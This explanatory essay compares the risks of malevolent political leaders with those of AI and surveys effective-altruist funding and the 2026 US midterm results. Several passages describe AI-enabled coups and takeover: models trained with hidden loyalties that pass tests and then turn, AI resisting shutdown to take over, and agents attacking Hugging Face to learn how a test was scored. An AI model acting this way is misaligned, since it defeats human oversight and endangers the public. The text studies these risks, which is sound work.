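In August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. But the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

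South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past them and within hours voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not complied. Yoon denied giving that order. His defenders say he was only warning an opposition that had paralysed his government with impeachments and budget cuts. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. If the commander's account is right, armed robots that obeyed the president might have emptied the chamber before the vote.

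Refusing orders often fails to stop a ruler, because the ruler needs only enough other people to obey. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other units opened fire.

AI would change the odds partly because copies of a model tend to behave alike. Imagine a coup that needs 20 commanders, each with an independent 95 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is

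0.95^20 = 36 percent.

If 20 copies of one AI model replaced them, the copies would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance would be close to 95 percent.

Rulers also depend on people's work, since taxes pay for armies. A general strike can bring down a government only if the government needs the strikers' work. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AI as capable as people concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions.

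### The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups

In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people would make such a coup possible even in an established democracy.

A head of state could openly make AI systems loyal to himself. Armies have a reason to adopt AI that reacts faster than soldiers, and he could cite the chain of command to claim the right to decide whose orders it takes. He could then replace soldiers and officials until the machines could hold the capital without them. This would take years, and it would need money from a legislature and work from engineers and officers who might refuse. People could still stop it, but they would have to act early, when each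 step looked like ordinary modernisation. A war or a race with a rival country would make that harder. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon has already insisted on AI that it can use for any lawful purpose, although that is very different from demanding AI that obeys one man.

Someone without public office could seize power through AI models with hidden loyalties. An AI company's chief executive, for example, might have a model trained to serve him secretly. The model would behave well in tests, and armies and ministries would adopt it. Once enough copies were in place, it would turn against them. If AI models help train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

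Experiments give this idea some support. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is far easier than judging when to stage a coup. Auditors may also be able to find a hidden aim. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its workings or training data, failed.

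A small group could also gain power by keeping the strongest AI systems to itself. It could have thousands of copies work on weapons, hacking, propaganda and strategy, while everyone else had only weaker AI for defence. These abilities would not guarantee power, and rivals may catch up within months. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about a period when AI speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months could then grow very large.

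| Route to a coup | Main safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Government AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup; divided control over military systems | The law may be unclear in a crisis, and a leader can dismiss officials who object |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits; AI from several suppliers for critical systems | Auditors need deep access to the models, and companies guard it |
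| Exclusive access | Sharing the strongest systems with several bodies, including other branches of government | Every extra user is another chance of theft or misuse |

These safeguards rely heavily on the cooperation of the people they would restrain. A president who intends a coup will not willingly give the legislature AI as good as his own. The safeguards therefore have the best chance if governments and companies adopt them before anyone knows who would benefit from not having them.

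All the routes also depend on somebody being able to make a highly capable AI system obey. If nobody can, an attempted coup could end in loss of control, because a would-be dictator who replaces his staff with AI may lose power to it. He would also have removed the people who might have noticed that the systems were pursuing aims of their own.

### Lock-in

Lock-in means an arrangement of power or values that can no longer be undone. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to achieve something like it in the fourteenth century BC by suppressing the worship of every god but Aten. After his death the Egyptians went back to their old gods and demolished many of his monuments. Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain for 36 years, assured the country that he had left everything "tied up and well tied". After he died in 1975, his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, helped dismantle the dictatorship, and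 by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution.

Franco depended on other people to carry out his wishes, and they had their own aims. In 2022 Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could remove this weakness. A ruler could describe his aims to an AI system in great detail and store identical copies in many places. The copies could check one another for errors, run the police and the army, and interpret the ruler's instructions in new situations. Unlike Juan Carlos, they would have no reason to change course after the ruler died. Finnveden and his co-authors thought such institutions could last for millions of years or longer.

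Nobody can test a claim about millions of years. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* accepts that lock-in is possible but describes its author's main case for it as "pretty hand-wavy" and admits that no in-depth technical report supports it. A dictatorship could also fall to a foreign enemy, even if its machines were loyal. To remove that threat permanently, it would have to rule the world or reach a lasting settlement with every rival. A ruler might also change his mind, or leave instructions so vague that his AI systems interpreted them in ways he would have hated.

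### How dictatorships have ended

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, traced 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by its rules, written or unwritten, about which group leaders come from and who influences them. When an autocrat loses power, the same group may stay in power, as in Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak succeeded Anwar Sadat after Sadat was assassinated in 1981. Democracy may follow, or another group may set up a new autocracy, as Iran's clerics did after the Shah fell in 1979.

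Autocracy was already durable without AI. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and over half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of the changes led to democracy.

A country can stay autocratic for a very long time without any ruler's aims being locked in. Geddes and colleagues point out that Iran has had no democratic period since 1925, yet the clerics who replaced the Shah's governing elite pursued very different policies. Lock-in would require a ruler's own regime to survive, and no regime can yet be shown to have become permanent.

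The ways autocrats have lost power suggest what AI would need to prevent to keep a leader in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10 percent in the decade to 2012. Revolts rose from 4 percent of exits to 12 percent after the Cold War. The other autocrats died in office, lost civil wars, or left through constitutional processes such as elections and term limits.

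A coup takes only a handful of people, while a revolt that topples a dictator takes tens of thousands and usually needs some soldiers to stand aside. AI soldiers and AI surveillance could block both. Coups and revolts together accounted for only about a fifth of recent exits from power, but AI could matter more than that share suggests because many of the other exits also depended on people's power to refuse to obey. Erich Honecker officially resigned as East Germany's leader in October 1989, but his colleagues had forced him out while crowds filled the streets. An autocrat may respect a term limit because he doubts the army would support him if he broke it.

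Blocking revolts would also close the most promising path to democracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45 percent of the revolts that removed an autocrat between 1950 and 2012, compared with 10 percent of successful coups and 20 percent of all autocrats' exits from power.

Autocrats already use technology against protest. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) found in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that dictatorships increasingly rely on digital tools. Democracy Digest quotes the same researchers as finding that autocracies that use digital repression face a lower risk of protests. The tools may not explain the whole difference, because better-organised governments may be more likely to buy them. Technology has also helped protesters, because social media lets people learn how many others share their anger.

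Of the ways a ruler can lose power, death seems the hardest for AI to prevent, unless it also brings great advances in medicine. Lock-in therefore depends on whether AI can keep a regime to its founder's aims after he dies. We cannot learn this from the history of dictatorships, because no past ruler had such a system.

A secure dictator might be less dangerous in one way. Geddes and colleagues cite several studies that found dictators are more likely to start wars if they fear punishment after losing office. A ruler whose machines kept him securely in power would have less of that fear. But if he started a war for another reason, he would have no soldiers who could mutiny and few bereaved families to face.

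### Takeover by a person or by an AI system

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that a person taking over the world would be no better than an AI system doing so.

He observes that current AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers choose what to reward in an AI system and can monitor it far more closely than any parent can watch a child. He therefore expects the average future AI system to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

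Neither an average AI system nor an average person would take over the world. Suppose that 9 in 10 people would use absolute power in a way that scores 2 on some moral scale, and the rest would score −4. Among AI systems, 9 in 10 would score 6 and the rest −8. The average is then 1.4 for people and 4.6 for AI systems. But if only the worst tenth of each ever seizes power, people score −4 and AI systems −8, so the AI takeover is worse. Davidson accepts that something like this could happen, because people know much less about the values of future AI systems than about the range of human values.

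He doubts the effect is that strong. Whether a system seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects laws and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its long-term aims are. A system might value human happiness, refuse to be switched off, and take over to promote happiness. Its takeover would prove that developers had failed to make it accept correction, but would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent values.

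Another reason to fear a human takeover is that someone who seizes control of the world is likely to have unusually strong malevolent traits, and may want revenge or enjoy other people's pain. Davidson thinks an AI system is much less likely to have such motives. He also expects an AI system able to take over to be competent enough to avoid disastrous mistakes in handling threats or dangerous inventions, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well.

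There are also good reasons to think that a takeover by AI would be worse than one by a human ruler. Rulers often use cruelty to get or keep power, and a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less use for it. Most people also value friendship, love and games, so even a selfish ruler might leave a world that people would recognise as partly good. Future AI systems, by contrast, may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity. In Davidson's examples, such a system might learn to seek constant progress and to avoid anything the task doesn't require. If it took over with these aims, it might fill the future with activity of little value to anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 to learn how a test was scored are an early example of the drive that worries him.

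A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also noted that readers were treating "might be worse" as "will be worse". Another reason to prefer a human takeover is that the human would probably leave survivors, who may one day find a way to undo what he did.

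Davidson's argument is strongest when the ruler is sadistic, since such a ruler could produce a future worse than extinction. If the ruler is vain or greedy but does not enjoy others' suffering, the argument depends on AI systems having good values even after their training has failed in another respect. Neither Davidson nor his critics can yet observe the kind of AI system they are discussing.

### Malice and recklessness

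Jim Buhler, who writes about long-term risks, argued in 2023 that a malevolent person in control of very advanced AI would be far more dangerous than an irresponsible one. An irresponsible person might cause extinction by accident, but a malevolent one would be more willing to risk it, might deliberately increase the risk, and could bring about something worse, such as a society that keeps people alive to suffer. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes malevolent people's access to transformative technology as probably the most serious case.

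Buhler also thinks malevolent people are more likely to attempt lock-in, because generous people would want later generations to be free to correct their mistakes, and careless people would probably not bother to make their aims permanent. His examples of rulers who wanted lasting influence include Akhenaten and the Nazis, with their "Thousand-Year Reich".

He admits that he is very uncertain and spent only a few weeks on the subject. Recklessness is surely more common than extreme malevolence, so it could cause more harm in total even if each case is less terrible. Ordinary security, such as measures that keep thieves from copying a company's models, would also stop many malevolent people without anyone having to identify them.

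### Central control and wide access

Measures against losing control of AI can make a coup easier. Suppose a government takes over all advanced AI work and moves it to one guarded site. It could slow the work down, require full testing and stop thieves from copying the models. But whoever controlled the site, possibly the president, would have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Harry Truman's decision to take control of nuclear weapons away from generals had a similar drawback, because it let one person decide whether to use them.

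If many companies, universities and branches of government have AI systems of similar ability, none can easily overpower the rest, and outsiders can check them for hidden loyalties. But with wide access, a pause in development needs everyone's agreement, careless developers can release misaligned systems, and terrorists can use whatever the public can use. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public, but regularly holding models back would also widen the gap between the companies and everyone else.

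Whether central control of AI or wide access to it is safer depends partly on how bad a coup would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose central control leaves a 4 percent chance of catastrophic loss of control and a 5 percent chance of a successful coup, while wide access leaves 7 percent and 1 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, wide access is slightly better, with a total of 8 percent against 9. If loss of control is twice as bad, central control is better, with a weighted total of 13 (2 × 4 + 5) against 15 (2 × 7 + 1).

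Both arrangements could also fail at what they are supposed to do well. A secret state project might miss faults that outside critics would find, or race recklessly against another country's project. Wide access would not stop a president who already commanded the only robot army. In December 2024 Hadshar and Davidson considered whether Western countries should merge their most advanced AI work into a single project. They leaned against it, largely because it would concentrate power, but found its effect on the race with China hard to predict.

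Some measures reduce both the risk that leaders use AI to seize power and the risk from misaligned AI. An auditor who searches a model for secret loyalties may also find misaligned aims that nobody intended. Dario Amodei wants outside evaluators in every leading AI company, and they could watch the executives as well as the models. A government could also keep the models in a few secure places while giving its legislature and courts their own access to them.

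The best protection against a coup may be AI that refuses to take part, as the Soviet Alpha unit did, but people who fear losing control of AI want systems that never resist their operators. Developers could partly reconcile these aims by training a system to refuse an order to arrest the legislature, yet always let its operators switch it off. A usurper who needed the system's help would gain nothing by switching it off. He could still retrain it to obey him, unless any change to the system required the consent of several people who did not all answer to him.

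## How effective altruists have weighed the two causes

Effective altruists have argued for more than a decade about which dangers deserve their money and careers. They have put far more of both into AI than into improving political leadership. Since 2025 some have moved towards politics, partly because they expect political leaders to decide how carefully companies build AI.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

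Effective altruists usually compare problems by importance (how large a problem is), tractability (how far extra effort would reduce it) and neglectedness (how little effort it receives now). 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, has defined the three so that multiplying them gives the good done by an extra dollar:

Effective altruists often compare causes by estimating how much good an extra dollar would do. They multiply the problem's scale, meaning the good done per share of the problem solved; its tractability, meaning the share solved per percentage increase in resources; and its neglectedness, meaning the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

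The last factor explains why crowded fields score poorly. A gift of $1 million adds 1 percent to a field with $100 million, but only 0.01 percent to one with $10 billion. The table applies the formula to invented figures.

| Problem | Lives saved by solving it | Present spending | Share solved by doubling spending | Lives saved by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad leadership | 10 million | $10 billion | 2% | 20 |
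| Unsafe AI | 5 million | $100 million | 2% | 1,000 |
| Weak checks on nuclear orders | 1 million | $5 million | 2% | 4,000 |

In this example, bad leadership is twice as large a problem as unsafe AI, but the next million dollars does 50 times as much good if it is spent on AI. Weak checks on nuclear orders are one small part of the leadership problem. Hardly anyone works on strengthening those checks, so the same million does four times as much good there as on AI. A donor's conclusion can therefore depend on whether "leadership" means all of politics or one neglected task within it.

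Sometimes a problem is neglected because nothing works, so a small budget alone does not make the problem a good use of money. The formula also assumes that extra spending brings a steady gain, but a candidate whose extra spending raises her share of the vote from 45 to 49 percent still loses.

### How the rankings changed

80,000 Hours published a profile in 2017 on "improving institutional decision-making", meaning helping governments and other powerful bodies forecast better and avoid known errors of judgement. It placed this work just below its top priorities. It argued that nobody knows which disaster will come next, but wiser governments would handle any of them better. The idea was hard to turn into a plan because it covered every institution from the White House to the World Bank. Better procedures would also help a government with bad aims achieve them.

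After Althaus and Baumann published their 2020 essay on malevolent leaders, 80,000 Hours listed the subject as a potential highest priority area, along with great-power conflict and the protection of liberal democracy. By August 2026 its page *Risks from malevolent actors* rated the subject lower, as "sometimes recommended". 80,000 Hours says there that this work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact openings in it than in its top priorities and is unsure how large the problem is. Very few people work on malevolent leaders, so the lower rating seems to reflect doubts about tractability more than a belief that others are already dealing with the problem.

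AI, by contrast, has become a higher priority. It has been at or near the top of 80,000 Hours' list for years, and in March 2025 the charity announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The charity still covers leadership, but now largely through AI. For example, its page on malevolent actors directs readers to an interview with Tom Davidson about AI-enabled coups.

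### Where the money went

The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and in 2025 it offered $40 million for technical research on AI safety. Its grants for better decision-making were smaller. For example, it gave about $6.3 million over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose surveys supply many of the published estimates of these dangers.

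The categories overlap because the Georgetown centre advises governments on technology, so its $55 million went toward informing leaders as well as toward work on AI. Moskovitz and Tuna have also spent their own money on politics, beginning with $20 million to oppose Trump's 2016 campaign.

Another funder briefly promised more support for work on political leadership. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, listed great-power relations and better institutions among its interests. By June 2022 it had committed about $132 million across all its causes. It closed that November when his exchange, FTX, collapsed, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

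Private money for preventing nuclear war has shrunk too. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about half of it, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. That left roughly $30 million a year worldwide. 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and spending has grown a lot since. Governments spend far more than donors on nuclear security, but they rarely fund outside criticism of their launch procedures.

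### Dickens, MacAskill and Brennan

Michael Dickens, who has published the reasoning behind his donations since 2015, ranks misaligned AI as the biggest existential risk in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) and puts the chance of disaster at around 50 percent. He wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until somebody proves it safe. He considers campaigning for a ban a bad plan, but less bad than any other he has heard. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, a small group that organises protests and letters to Congress and gets no support from grantmakers.

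Dickens considers both the size of a problem and how much money already goes to it. If an AI system aligned with human wishes has an 80 percent chance of being good for animals, he argues, the remaining 20 percent is a smaller danger than misalignment. But work on it receives much less than 20 percent as much money as work on misalignment, so an extra dollar may do more there. He still gives to AI safety because the advocacy he favours is also very short of money. In 2025 he became more worried about malevolent people gaining control of advanced AI, and he thinks, without much confidence, that a pause is the best answer to that danger too.

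William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, thinks the movement defines the AI problem too narrowly. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), he urges it to take on the whole transition to a society with AGI. His list of causes includes AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence. He suggests about 15 percent of the movement's people work on causes outside its established ones for now, and 30 percent or more later.

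MacAskill relies heavily on neglectedness. A technical AI safety researcher can start on about $1 million a year, including shares in the company, and several fellowships train people for such jobs. Almost nothing comparable exists for someone who wants to prevent a coup. The lack of organisations also makes the field hard to enter, so he expects most people to take other jobs at first and switch when the field is ready. He concedes that his argument may look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because preventing it would then matter more than everything else, but he says several people who think a takeover is much more likely than he does agree with him. Their agreement is weak evidence, since he doesn't name them or give their reasons, but the argument from neglect holds for anyone who thinks the dangers are of similar size.

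Ozy Brennan, who writes the blog Thing of Things, prefers ordinary electoral politics. In *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)*, Brennan advises American citizens and permanent residents to give to political candidates, most of them Democrats in close races. Brennan cites Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, his efforts to concentrate power in the presidency, the cuts to foreign aid, the war with Iran, and AI.

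Brennan thinks AGI could plausibly arrive either by about 2032 or several decades later. If it comes early, Trump's administration will write the first rules for it. Brennan distrusts the administration, which seldom consults experts and takes advice on AI from Marc Andreessen, an investor who profits from the technology. Trump's defenders would reply that he is entitled to choose his officials, that the aid agency was wasteful, and that light regulation keeps the United States ahead of China. Brennan partly agrees about the agency, much of whose spending did less good than handing out cash would have.

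Dickens and Brennan rank the two causes differently, but both pay for attempts to change what politicians do. Dickens ranks AI first and funds people who lobby Congress. Brennan is most alarmed by a president and supports candidates partly because of what they would do about AI.

### The forum debate on American democracy

In February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum applied the three criteria to American democracy. The contributor judged the problem very important and moderately neglected, but was unsure how much anyone could do. The proposals included funding lawsuits and supporting members of Congress whom Elon Musk might try to unseat for defying Trump.

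Some readers objected that effective altruists would achieve little in politics. They argued that the movement had failed the year before to get an AI safety bill, SB 1047, past California's governor, which should have been easier than changing a presidential election. One critic thought effective altruists had poor political instincts, and cited the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023. A defender answered that campaigns have plenty of charming people and too few who will tell a candidate what the data show. Supporters also pointed to the movement's record in global health, where its evaluators had helped donors find better charities, and suggested evaluating groups that defend democracy in the same way.

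Another reader doubted that democracy helped economic growth, and so doubted that its decline would make people worse off. This reader also thought effects on animals might outweigh those on people. Others replied that growth isn't all that matters, and that the realistic alternative to democracy in the United States was one party using the state to cripple its rivals.

The most direct opponent, a commenter, denied that democracy was in serious danger and did not expect Trump to interfere with free elections or openly defy a court. In the commenter's view, a president who dismisses officials makes them accountable to the voters who elected him. The commenter also tentatively expected Trump to lower the risk of nuclear or biological catastrophe by settling the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

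Since then, the war with Iran has weakened the hope that Trump would lower the danger. According to Brennan, Trump has also openly defied as many as one in three of the court orders against him. But the November 2026 elections went ahead, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

The administration did try to interfere in Alaska, suing to stop the state from certifying the result if the Republican senator Dan Sullivan lost because of another candidate with the same name, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). It had some reason for concern, since a shared name can confuse voters, and investigators are still looking into how the second Sullivan came to run. A judge dismissed the case, and the government dropped its appeal, according to The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan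 concedes Senate race*. This suggests American institutions were stronger than the most worried contributors feared, though one election cannot show that they will hold in 2028.

### Whether politics is crowded

Politics as a whole is one of the most crowded causes in the world. The 2024 American federal elections cost roughly $15 billion. In 2026, Musk alone spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In Iowa's Senate race, outside groups spent more than $100 million on top of the $30 million the candidates raised, according to KJZZ's *Democrat Josh Turek wins the Senate seat in Iowa* (2026).

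Some kinds of political work can still be short of money. Dickens gives to PauseAI US partly because he knows of nobody else running letter-writing campaigns on AI safety. In February 2025, the forum contributor thought that few people were resisting Trump, because he acted too quickly for them to keep up. The contributor began to doubt this after hearing about protests across the country.

AI politics became well funded within a single election cycle. Public First, a network that wants stricter regulation and has money from Anthropic and safety advocates, spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Its main rival, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is backed by Andreessen and other investors, spent at least $54 million. AI politics may have been neglected in 2024, but donors can no longer use that as a reason to fund it.

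### Whether legal limits leave room for small donors

US law lets one person give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Brennan argues that this gives small donors an unusual opportunity. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of effective altruist funding, so most causes that need $7,000 can get it from Moskovitz, but a candidate who has already received the maximum from him can't get any more. Giving the maximum to everyone on Brennan's list would have cost any donor $64,000.

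The limits do not apply to super PACs, which may spend as much as they like on an election but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Billionaires can therefore still buy most of what a campaign needs. Brennan replies that candidates use money better, because broadcasters charge them less for advertisements and they can use their own polling to decide where to advertise. Candidates can also spend the money on staff. These advantages are real, but they make each dollar only some multiple more effective, and super PACs can outspend small donors many times over.

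The size of the race matters too. In Iowa, $7,000 was about 0.005 percent of the money that candidates and outside groups put in. The Colorado Sun's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026) reports that Rutinel, a state legislator, had raised a little over $4 million by his June primary in Colorado. A $3,500 donation was nearly 0.1 percent of what he had raised. Small donors probably have the most influence early, on candidates few people have heard of.

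### Whether money changes elections

Winners usually spend more than losers, but donors also prefer candidates who are likely to win. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt accounted for this by studying House of Representatives races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so that their personal strengths largely cancelled out. He found that an extra $100,000 (about $250,000 in today's money) added less than a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share.

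In a district with 300,000 voters, a third of a point is 1,000 votes, which works out at $250 a vote. A gift of $7,000 would then move at most 28 votes and change the gap between the candidates by 56. Suppose a donor thinks that the result could fall anywhere between a 15,000-vote defeat and a 15,000-vote win, with every margin equally likely. The chance that the gift decides the race is

56 / 30,000 = 0.19 percent,

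or about 1 in 540. At that rate it would take about $3.8 million to win one extra seat. That might be a bargain if the seat decided who controls Congress, and poor value if it only added to a large majority.

Later experiments suggest that how well campaigns persuade voters depends on the kind of race. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising persuade voters in general elections was zero. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to rely on. Getting supporters to the polls is easier than changing minds. In Michigan in 2006, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer raised turnout from 30 to 38 percent with letters that told people whether they and their neighbours had voted before.

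Campaign spending can also fail to win primaries. In 2022 a super PAC that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost the Democratic primary by about 18 points, and Brennan thinks the spending may have hurt him by making him look like a cryptocurrency candidate. In June 2026 Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a primary in Manhattan even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, compared with the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him.

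### The results in November 2026

Rutinel and Scott Wiener had the closest ties to AI safety of the candidates on Brennan's list, and both won. Rutinel had supported protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. He led the Republican Gabe Evans by about 56 percent to 41, a margin of more than 32,000 votes, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026). Wiener wrote SB 53, which requires AI companies in California to plan against catastrophes. His opponent in San Francisco, Connie Chan, conceded when he led 55 percent to 44 with a little over half the votes counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

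Two Senate candidates on the list also won: Josh Turek in Iowa and Mary Peltola in Alaska, where she received 50.1 percent of first-choice votes. Bill Hill lost the race for Alaska's House seat to the Republican Nick Begich, who reached 51 percent after officials redistributed the votes of eliminated candidates (Huang 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*).

These wins are weak evidence that the donations worked. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and CBS News' *Josh Turek wins Iowa 2026 Senate election* (2026) attributes Turek's win partly to tariffs, fuel prices and the war. Evans had won his seat by about 2,000 votes in 2024, so donors had good reason to expect another close race, but Rutinel won by far more than their donations could explain. Money may have mattered more in Rutinel's primary, where a super PAC financed by Chris Larsen, a technology investor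 who favours regulating AI, spent $980,000 to help him. But groups that support Latino candidates spent $3 million, and he won easily.

Wiener's race is a better case for targeted giving. Both candidates were Democrats, so the national swing helped neither, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Brennan had recommended Wiener only to donors who care especially about AI safety, because a Democrat was certain to hold the seat. Brennan had also argued that it is cheaper to persuade Democrats to choose a particular Democrat than to win over Republicans, which fits the experiments on primaries. But Wiener was already a well-known state senator, and nobody can say whether he would have lost with less money.

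The networks' success rates are misleading. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this can inflate a success rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election was on the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

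### What partisanship costs AI safety

American donations are public, so someone who gives to Democrats may lose the chance of a job in a Republican administration. Brennan advises readers who could take such a job not to donate, and probably to accept the job, because officials who resisted Trump's worst ideas did much to restrain him in his first term. Several forum contributors also feared that AI safety groups would lose their access to the government if they opposed it openly. One critic of Trump posted anonymously to avoid possible reprisals at work.

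AI safety advocates need Republican votes to pass laws. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat supported a bill, four Republicans would have to join them. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If voters and politicians come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, electing more Democrats could make the remaining Republican votes harder to get.

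The midterms may have polarised AI policy. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who campaigned against the technology industry and now promise to subpoena its executives. Dickens had wondered in 2025 whether candidates like Wiener and Bores might polarise the issue, and whether laws as weak as theirs were worth that risk.

Donors can limit the downside by backing both parties. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed testing AI systems for nuclear dangers, and Brennan refers Republican readers to a group that recommends candidates from their own party. Politicians also do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. He then supported state rules for AI that the group's funders oppose.

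MacAskill thinks effective altruists worry too much about their image. People on the left already distrust the movement's ties to billionaires, and people on the right resent its support for regulation, so a little more controversy would do less damage than it once would have. This is a fair argument for speaking frankly, but a weaker one for taking part in party politics. A senator may still meet a researcher whose views are annoying, but probably won't meet one who funded the senator's opponent.

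### What training and better procedures can do

Helping officials make better decisions avoids the problem of partisanship, and the best evidence for this approach comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave a random selection of them less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened before. Over the four years, trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 percent better than untrained ones. Working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also improved scores.

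The score in that tournament was the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gives 55 percent to an event that then occurs has an error of 0.45² = 0.20. A forecast of 57 percent would cut that error by about a tenth. That improvement is well worth an hour's work, but it would seldom change a president's decision by itself.

Other procedures have done less well. Intelligence agencies teach analysts to list rival explanations and test each piece of evidence against all of them. In a 2019 experiment with 50 analysts, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel found little evidence that this reduced analysts' bias towards their first idea, and some evidence that it made their judgements less consistent.

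It also matters whether people want the procedure. When eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical safety checklist, the death rate after operations fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, according to a study published in 2009. After the Canadian province of Ontario made its hospitals use such checklists, a study of 101 hospitals found that the death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could have been chance. One plausible reason is that many staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

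No one has run an experiment of this kind on heads of government. The closest case is a leader who changed his own methods, as Kennedy did between the Bay of Pigs invasion and the missile crisis. His advisers had hardly questioned the invasion plan, and during the crisis he sometimes left the room so that they would speak freely. Other things had also changed, including his experience and his trust in the generals, so the new procedure can't be the only reason his decisions improved. Kennedy also wanted to hear objections, and a trainer can't instill that wish in a leader who punishes people for raising them.

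## How governments and the public have weighed the two dangers

Governments and voters mostly respond to whatever has their attention, and rarely ask where an extra dollar would do the most good. As a result, much of the public argument about the dangers of political leaders and AI is about which of the two gets too much attention.

### The distraction argument

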